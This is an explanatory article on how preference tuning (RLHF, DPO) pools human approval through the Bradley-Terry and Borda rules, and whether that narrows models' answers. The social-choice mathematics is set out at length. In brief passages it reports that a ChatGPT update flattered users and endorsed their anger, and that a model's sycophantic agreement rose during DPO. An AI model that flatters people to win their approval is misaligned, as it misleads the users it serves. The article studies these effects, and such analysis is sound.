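# Does training AI models on average human approval make their answers and views more alike?

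## How people's approval becomes a training signal

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further, partly on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers pool those judgements into one score, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Researchers have asked whether this makes the answers more alike, and whether it also narrows the opinions that models express and that their users come to hold.

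### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a large body of documents. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including the harmful and biased ones. It also reproduces some of the variety of that data, so its continuations can differ a good deal if it is asked the same thing fifty times.

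The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still the standard account of the whole procedure. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the project's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For SFT, hired contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Imitation already involves selection, because whoever writes the examples sets the style that the model learns.

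Preference tuning comes next. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so developers collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor four to nine answers to the same prompt, asked for a ranking, and split it into pairs (four answers give six pairs, nine give thirty-six). They fitted a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

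The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". $P$, the preference probability, is the chance that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers the first answer to the second. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean an even split. If one answer's reward is one point higher, 73% of people prefer that answer, and if it is two points higher, 88% do. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to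 every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

The formula doesn't account for who is judging. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters always prefer the blunt answer and 40 always prefer the gentle one. The fitted gap is about 0.4, the same as if every rater chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When annotators really do want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to holding an election, and under idealised conditions the voting rule is the Borda count.

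With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This sequence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

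The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers to each prompt, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model it started from, usually the SFT model. $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over". KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model puts weight on answers that the old one seldom gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement, so a smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. (Halpern and colleagues use the same letter for the inverse, and in their formulas a large $\beta$ is the aggressive setting.)

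*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a model that drifts from the old one. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to, and the penalty also keeps the model's answers diverse, preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers. People who build these systems have therefore known for years that maximising reward can reduce variety. How well the penalty prevents this depends on its strength, $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, even a small gap in reward can shift a large share of the probability to the higher-reward answer.

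The main contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For any given reward, the objective above has one best model, and they turned that relation around, so that the reward appears as a function of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

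Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

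In each recorded comparison, $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser, and the average runs over all comparisons. Training raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers, with bigger steps where the model currently ranks the loser above the winner. DPO trains no second network and uses no reinforcement learning. It still pools raters' preferences, because it inherits the Bradley-Terry assumption and two raters who disagree push the same probabilities in opposite directions.

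### Whose approval

Critics and defenders often describe the target of this training as average population approval, a description that needs qualifying even for InstructGPT, where it should fit best. The population was about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI had chosen partly for how well they agreed with its researchers on a test task. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so most prompts had no votes to average. The reward model did the averaging, across thousands of different prompts.

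The contractors also followed written instructions, including one to reward epistemic humility. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the finished model hedged so much. For example, it said that too many factors were involved to predict accurately what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. That answer is hard to attribute to the preferences of people in general.

Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models fitted to four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labelers they were fitted to. The score therefore carried over well to similar people, but the new contractors came from the same vendors, so these results don't show whether it would carry over to the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues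 doubted that the average labeler's preference is the right target when labelers disagree, for instance where a text mainly affects a minority group.

Since then, developers have drawn on more sources of judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals that cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, and the resulting model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users' ratings evidently favoured different answers than the main reward signal did.

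People are still paid to read chatbot conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people read real ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text sources, a phrase that covers both human and machine preferences.

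Open training reports give a clearer view, and they show little direct use of human votes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a public base model into an assistant in eight stages without commissioning any new human annotation. The team began with SFT on nine million examples from public datasets, many of them written by other models. It then ran six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, with rewards largely from automatic checks and AI judges. The team put RLHF last to minimize the model's exposure to a learned reward, which is the easiest kind to game.

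Rufus-Air's last training stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, but left out the human verdicts. The scores came from an existing reward model, one of the family that Liu, Zeng and colleagues presented in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Liu and colleagues had gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators verified part of a first batch of roughly a million pairs, and language models guided by those human labels judged others. The second, much larger batch involved no human annotation. Human approval therefore reaches Rufus-Air indirectly, through several steps, and the Bradley-Terry formula still converts it into a number.

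For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers built DPO pairs by having a large model write every preferred answer and a very small one write every rejected answer, without anyone comparing the two. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the version for ordinary chat used 125,000 pairs of that kind, another 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. It also found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. Sycophancy, which people usually blame on training models to please raters, can therefore grow in preference tuning without new human votes, although the models that wrote and judged the answers had very probably been through approval training themselves.

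"Average" is the most accurate word in "average population approval". A reward model gives each answer a single score, whoever supplies the judgements, and DPO pools comparisons in the same way. "Population" is the least accurate, because none of these developers drew a representative sample of any population. The mix of pairs matters as well as the mix of people. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that the effective score shifts with who annotates which pairs, and with any oversampling of long or controversial answers. "Approval" accurately describes only part of the signal, since the rest comes mostly from mathematics, code and other work that a program can check. But Chang and colleagues use the learned preference score only for open-ended quality "where no hard verifier exists", and open-ended answers are the ones that could lose the most variety.

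### Three kinds of prompt

How much a loss of variety matters depends on the prompt. Some prompts have one right answer, such as a sum, a date, or a program that must pass its tests. Disagreement among raters on these prompts is mostly error, and pooling their ratings helps remove it. Rafailov and colleagues use the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its replies, and a model that always gives the correct answer loses nothing of value by being uniform.

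Other prompts have many equally good answers. The InstructGPT paper's illustrative prompts include requests for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach and for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in the comparison data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. A slight preference among raters for one version of the bear story is no reason to give everyone that version. Mode collapse, in which a model mostly gives one or a few of the acceptable answers, is clearly a loss for prompts like these.

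Informed people disagree on contested questions, such as whether voting should be compulsory, because they weigh things differently. A good answer has to deal with that disagreement, so a score that treats it as noise discards information. Contested questions also seem to be rare in the data. The InstructGPT labelers flagged answers that expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but these flags were too rare for the researchers to compare models on them. A reward model's score for an answer to a political question may therefore depend largely on what the model learned from other topics, such as recipes and emails. Liu and colleagues tagged their comparisons by how controversial they were, which helped to guide the annotation, but the finished reward model still gives each answer a single number.

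### The argument in steps

"More alike" can refer to a model's outputs, to the views it expresses, or to the views and writing of the people who use it. Any one of these can become more uniform without the others. A model might phrase its case for compulsory voting in a hundred ways but never argue against it. Another might give the same careful survey of both sides every time, favouring neither. Users might ignore a model's opinions and still pick up its turns of phrase.

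The case that approval training produces uniformity runs as follows:

1. Preference tuning trains a model to maximise a score that pools many people's approval.
2. Pooling favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others reject.
3. Maximising the score turns a modest lead in approval into near-certainty that the model will give the leading answer.
4. The model's outputs, and the views it expresses, narrow as a result.
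5. People who use the model take up its wording and its views, and so become more alike themselves.

The first premise describes InstructGPT fairly well but a pipeline like Olmo 3's only partly. The second is a claim about voting rules, which mathematics can largely settle once someone has specified who votes and on which answers. The third depends largely on the KL penalty. The Olmo 3 developers removed this penalty from their reinforcement learning and reported no over-optimisation, but most of their rewards came from automatic checks, where the aim is for the model to concentrate on the right answer.

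The fourth premise is that narrowing happens and that the earlier steps cause it. Showing that finished assistants vary less than base models would establish only that narrowing happens, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes between the two and could cause the narrowing by itself. The fifth premise is about people, and it could be true even of a model trained without preference labels, if enough people relied on that model.

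## What the pooled score measures

An idealised reward model follows a voting rule called the Borda count, so whether pooling favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones depends on how that rule works. Much of the disagreement about approval training is therefore an old disagreement about the rule, made harder because language models usually write the candidate answers.

### The Borda score

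Jean-Charles de Borda put the rule forward in eighteenth-century France. Voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point from every ballot for every rival placed below it. Dividing by the largest possible total turns the points into a number between 0 and 1. For answers to a prompt $x$, that number is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D_x}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $D_x$ is the mix of competing answers that raters see. The Borda score of $y$ is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn competitor.

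A developer can use this number directly as the reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a family of objectives, due to Azar and others, in which an answer's reward is the average of $\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$ over competing answers $y'$, where $\Psi$ is an increasing function the developer chooses. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, this average is the population-probability reward, which equals the Borda score by definition. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, works this way. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(q/(1-q))$, and the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the objective has the same optimum as DPO.

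The more surprising result concerns ordinary reward models, whose developers never set out to count Borda points.

### Why fitted rewards follow it

The theorem applies to a single prompt, when the developer knows the true preference probability for every pair of candidate answers and can set each answer's reward independently. The rewards with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss then rank the answers exactly by Borda score.

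Halpern and colleagues prove it in a few lines. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim D_x}\big[P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]$$

which is large when the rewards make people's actual choices look unlikely. At the minimum, nudging one answer's reward up or down cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative with respect to each reward must be zero. For answer $y$, that derivative is proportional to

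$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

This is the predicted win rate of $y$ minus its true win rate, averaged over opponents $z$. Setting it to zero at the best rewards $r^*$ gives

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]$$

The fitted model can therefore be wrong about particular comparisons, but the average win rate it predicts for each answer must be correct. The right-hand side depends on $y$ only through its reward and increases with that reward, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score.

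For example, someone asks whether to quit a job to write a novel and could get one of three answers. The blunt answer is "no". The balanced answer weighs the person's savings against their ambition and leans slightly one way. The disclaimer says that everyone's circumstances differ and suggests a financial adviser. Suppose 51% of people rank the blunt answer first, the balanced answer second and the disclaimer third, while the other 49% rank the balanced answer first, the disclaimer second and the blunt answer third. The table shows the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's, with the fitted model's prediction in brackets.

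| Answer | Over blunt | Over balanced | Over disclaimer | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 51% (33%) | 51% (69%) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Balanced | 49% (67%) | – | 100% (82%) | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| Disclaimer | 49% (31%) | 0% (18%) | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

The balanced answer easily gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers the blunt answer to each of the alternatives. The fitted model predicts that two thirds of people would choose the balanced answer over the blunt one, when slightly under half would. No set of three rewards can reproduce all the true percentages, and the best compromise puts the balanced answer above the blunt one because everyone prefers the balanced answer to the disclaimer.

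Ernst Zermelo published the equation at the centre of the proof in 1929, nearly ninety years before RLHF, in a paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry, Ford and others later rediscovered it. All of them assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the theorem to RLHF and broadened it to cover "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that influences a rater but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or whether the instructions asked for helpful answers or harmless ones. The reward model averages over all of it by the Borda rule.

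DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the reward implicit in a DPO-trained model also follows the Borda order. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

However, the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons for each prompt and a reward model that can choose each score freely. Real comparisons are limited, and a real reward model is one network that scores every answer to every prompt, so changing one score can change others. The result still holds fairly well in small simulations. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores agreed closely with Borda scores, and Shirali and colleagues found the same of DPO "to a large extent". For a production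 system, it is safer to say that fitting moves the scores toward Borda scores than that the finished scores match them.

### Compromise or blandness

Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it rewards mediocrity. As Halpern and colleagues summarise the complaint, bland answers that many people moderately accept can have an advantage over distinctive ones that draw both strong support and strong opposition. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each benefit users more on average (1.33 units against 1), but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. Its lead is small, about 0.503 to 0.498, so the example's importance depends on how much training amplifies small leads.

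The Borda count doesn't lower an answer's score just because people disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose the answer they like better, an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings. An answer in the exact middle of everyone's ranking scores 0.5, and so does one that half the population ranks first and the other half last. If 60% rank it first and 40% last, it scores 0.6 and beats the middling answer. In the novel-writing example, the blandest answer, the disclaimer, comes last. The balanced answer wins because 49% of people rank it first and everyone else ranks it second, which is well above the middle.

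The argument's second premise therefore needs rewording. Pooling by Borda favours answers that most people rank high over answers that a bare majority ranks first and everyone else ranks last. Whether the favoured answers are bland depends on people's second choices. On a political question, for example, a cautious survey of both sides will win if raters who disagree with each other all mildly like it, but not if they find it evasive.

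Defenders of the rule regard its tendency towards compromise as a merit. Where people disagree, giving everyone an answer that no group strongly objects to seems fairer than giving them the favourite of 51%. This is a good argument when everyone has to receive the same answer, or when a system used by all sides ought not to take one of them. It is much weaker for the summaries, because a chatbot can write a long summary for one person and a short one for another instead of giving both a medium one. The same is true of stories, gift ideas and most other brainstorming requests.

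The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51% who like the blunt answer ranked the balanced one last instead of second, the balanced answer's score would drop to 0.49 and the disclaimer's would rise to 0.50, so the blunt answer would win with 0.51. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users who click thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons might have more if they care how a chatbot talks about their cause.

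### Majority votes

The blunt answer in the example is the Condorcet winner, since a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. A seemingly clerical step in preparing the data can make the pooled score favor it too. When several people have judged the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's verdict and discard the split as noise. The resulting data include the blunt answer's win over the balanced one, but not the 49% who disagreed. The Borda score computed from such data is the fraction of head-to-head contests that an answer wins, a method known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, the blunt answer scores 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the disclaimer 0.

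Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model fitted to majority verdicts gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, whenever there is one. They suggest that ordinary RLHF already behaves this way because at most one person usually labels each comparison, so each pair already has a yes-or-no result. They offer this as a reason why RLHF works well despite its theoretical faults.

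In a 51–49 contest, one randomly chosen rater sides with the minority 49% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence of what the majority prefers. The reward model finds the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the answer most people prefer. But because the model generalises, training it on thousands of similar pairs with one label each will tend to recover the original split. InstructGPT's data mostly had this form, and Borda is probably the better description of it.

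Majority rule wouldn't make answers more varied. It replaces the compromise with the majority's favourite, and it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one. A 49% minority has some influence on the outcome under Borda, but under Copeland it has none on any contest it loses.

Sometimes there is no majority favourite. If one third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, and all three Borda scores are 0.5. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the probability of a cycle somewhere in the preferences approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, so the scores either tie or break the cycle at an arbitrary point. Some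 alternative training objectives spread the model's answers over the cycle instead.

### How much people care

Economists often judge a policy by its average utility, which is how much people gain or lose on average. The Borda count instead measures how often people prefer an option to the alternatives, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. The standard illustration comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues. A company trains an assistant to help high-school students with college admissions. It asks its customers, most of them well off, whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

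Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and gain 1 unit each if the assistant leaves the grant out, while the other 20% are poorer and gain 50 units each if the assistant mentions it. Mentioning the grant is worth an average of 10 units per customer and leaving it out is worth 0.8, yet leaving it out wins the vote 80 to 20. If the poorer customers gained only 2 units each, leaving the grant out would be the better policy (0.8 against 0.4), but the vote would still be 80 to 20. A method that uses only the votes therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

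Pooled, anonymous votes don't carry enough information to show how strongly people prefer an answer. Choice frequencies do carry some, because in the Bradley-Terry formula a person who cares a lot chooses more consistently than one who barely cares. They would be enough if the developer could question one person again and again. But suppose a pool of people choose one answer over another 55% of the time. Two very different populations could produce that result. In one, everyone prefers the answer by 0.2 units. In the other, three quarters prefer it by 1 unit and one quarter would lose 5 units by it, for an average loss of half a unit.

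Several proofs generalize this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons by people who choose consistently. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that average utilities cannot be recovered even with just two noisy Bradley-Terry raters and two answers, and Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous model of choice. Learning more about each rater can solve the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, even two comparisons from the same person can be enough under fairly mild conditions, and the time people take to decide may also indicate how much they care.

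Borda and average utility give the same ranking if the differences among raters amount to random variation of the same sort for every answer. Ignoring how strongly raters feel also has a benefit, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, because a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. But ignoring intensity is mostly bad for the survival of answers that only a minority prefers. The obvious reason to keep such an answer is that it matters a great deal to the few who want it, and anonymous comparisons can capture very little of how much it matters to them.

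Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people can lose by this as "distortion", the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between answers by a Bradley-Terry formula with sharpness $\eta$. (The paper calls this sharpness $\beta$, which is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) At $\eta = 5$, someone with utility 1 for one answer and 0 for another picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

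When each person contributes one comparison and there are many candidates, no rule whatever can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\eta = 5$. The proof builds a population that hides its best answer. A small minority gives one special answer the full mark and everything else zero. The majority gives that answer zero and everything else a tiny positive mark. With the right group sizes every comparison comes out at exactly 50–50, although the special answer is worth about two and a half times as much as any other on average. The votes conceal it because the logistic curve flattens out: a huge preference moves a person's choice by much less than its size would warrant.

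For the Borda count, and so for RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at most the square of that expression, or about 6.4 at $\eta = 5$. For large $\eta$, the worst case is at least about $\eta$, twice the unavoidable minimum. The finite upper bound is mildly reassuring, because Borda's distortion is infinite in the classical theory, where voters' choices have no randomness.

Limiting how far the model may move from its starting point (a KL limit) makes the distortion worse, and it can then grow exponentially in $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three answers. Raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, which the starting model almost never gives. The majority likes C best, likes A a little and doesn't like B at all. A tiny minority wants only B. Because of that minority, B wins against C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher reward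 than A. The KL limit prevents the model from moving to C, so it concentrates on B, which almost nobody wants.

These are worst cases, and they measure lost benefit, not how alike the answers are. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a distortion of 1 if that answer happens to be the best on average. Without a KL limit, the ideal that Gölz and colleagues compare against can be a single answer. A perfect measure of average utility would change which answer wins, and might let the Pell Grant advice win, but the model's answers would be just as uniform. The last example also shows that pooled approval doesn't always side with the majority.

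Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, also ranked models with a Bradley-Terry fit, so Gölz and colleagues apply their bounds to it. Developers who tune their models to climb such a leaderboard are optimizing for something close to a Borda score.

### Which answers are in the running

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with, so changing those answers can change the winner even if every rater's preferences stay the same. In the novel-writing example, the blunt answer beats the balanced one 51 to 49 if raters see only those two. The balanced answer takes the lead once disclaimers make up more than 2% of the candidates. Shirali and colleagues give a similar case in which raising the frequency of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

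They also checked how often this could happen with real opinions. Using 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, they estimated how much different groups valued each response option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions, about a fifth, and held in the rest. The top option could change in 136. In half of the 306, a moderate change in how often the options appeared was enough to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all options appeared equally often, "not too likely" came first, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. These estimates rely on a model of choice, because nobody in the surveys compared the options in pairs.

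For language models, this problem matters most when some answers are near-copies of others. Suppose that 55% of people prefer advice to rent (X) over advice to buy (Y). Now add Y′, a clumsier version of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X still wins 55% of its comparisons and scores 0.55. Y wins 45% of the time against X and every time against Y′, so it scores 0.725 and ranks first. With four such copies, Y would score 0.89. Y's score rises because it always beats its copies, even though they add no information about renting and buying.

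A model that writes its own candidates will often give the usual answer in a dozen wordings and the unusual one only once. The best-worded version of the usual answer then gets easy wins over the other versions, while the unusual answer has no other versions to beat. If candidate sets in practice lack variety, the pooled score could make the model's answers still more alike, even where most people would prefer the less common answer.

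Procaccia and colleagues propose to correct this by weighting answers by how unusual they are. Each candidate becomes a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Its weight $w(y)$ is the share of the whole space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In their illustration, three candidates sit at corners of a square with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the outer corners leaves the pair with 0.42 between them, while the other two slip only to 0.34 and 0.24. The fitted rewards then follow a weighted Borda score,

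$$B_w(y) = \sum_{y'} w(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

in which an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie. They prove that adding a sufficiently close copy hardly changes the rewards, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly from one text to the next.

That proviso rules out the example of renting and buying. If preferences were smooth, people would split almost evenly between two nearly identical texts, but everyone prefers Y to Y′. Because of that preference, Y still wins, by 0.60 to 0.525, when X has a weight of one half and the two versions of Y have a quarter each. So the weighting deals with copies that are interchangeable, but it doesn't help when small differences in polish decide every vote. Its results also depend on the map of similarity. If the map places a polite refusal next to a polite agreement, the weighting will count two opposed answers as copies.

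A small test with the prompt "Describe Paris" illustrates the weighting. Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions and play three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest, but scored art highest after they added near-copies to the data. The rewards from the weighted version hardly changed. The test shows that copies can reverse a ranking, but it used only one prompt and simulated raters, and it leaves open how often this happens in real data.

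### When the reward model has to generalise

So far each answer has had its own score. Under that condition, the Borda count satisfies unanimity, the very modest requirement that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they work from features that many answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that scoring answers by shared features can violate even unanimity.

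The paper's reward models score an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Its counterexample has three main answers with two features each: $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. A majority ranks them a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. To fit the majority, the model gives the first feature a positive weight. Each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of c, $c'$, differs very slightly, with less of the first feature and more of the second, and every voter prefers it to $c$. The model still scores $c'$ lower than $c$, because the comparisons among a, b and c involve large feature differences and dominate the fit, and the weight that suits them lowers the score of $c'$. Ranking $c'$ above $c$ would worsen the fit elsewhere more than it would improve the fit on this pair.

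Ge and colleagues prove that the failure occurs with a broad family of loss functions, not just Bradley-Terry, and that linear rules based only on majority verdicts must also fail unanimity. They also construct a rule that satisfies unanimity, so the failure is avoidable in principle. A somewhat more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid it. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that rewards built from polynomials of limited degree also fail, but that linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the comparisons evenly cover all directions of difference between answers. The theorem assumes fixed features, but modern reward models usually adjust theirs during training, so it applies to them only by analogy.

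The analogy still suggests that answers could become uniform even where raters wouldn't approve of the result. If a feature such as length or a reassuring tone wins most comparisons in the data, a reward model with limited flexibility may reward it on every prompt, including those where all the raters would have preferred a short or blunt reply. Answers would then grow alike in length and tone because of how the reward model generalises, and combining raters' preferences more fairly on each prompt wouldn't prevent it.

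## How maximising turns a majority into near-certainty

A reward model scores answers, but it doesn't determine how often the language model should give each one. Suppose 60% of people prefer one ending to a story and 40% prefer another. A fair reward model would give the more popular ending a modestly higher score. A developer could then have the language model write that ending 60% of the time, or every time. RLHF trains the model to maximise its average score, which favours writing the popular ending every time. This can remove variety even if the scores are fair.

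Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when training maximises average reward and nothing else restrains it, the best model gives the top-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Each answer counts towards the average in proportion to how often the model gives it, so giving a lower-scoring answer even occasionally lowers the average. If several answers tie for the top score, any split of the probability among them is equally good. Korbak and colleagues stress that the same collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They allow that this may matter less for a translation or a summary, where people mostly want the single best output.

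### The best model under a KL penalty

Developers usually add the KL penalty, which changes the answer. For a single prompt, dividing the RLHF objective by $\beta$ doesn't affect which model maximises it, and leaves

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new set of probabilities by reweighting the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

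where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)/\beta = \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and what remains is

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \log Z$$

$\log Z$ does not depend on the model being trained. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only best model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

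Comparing two answers makes $Z$ drop out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

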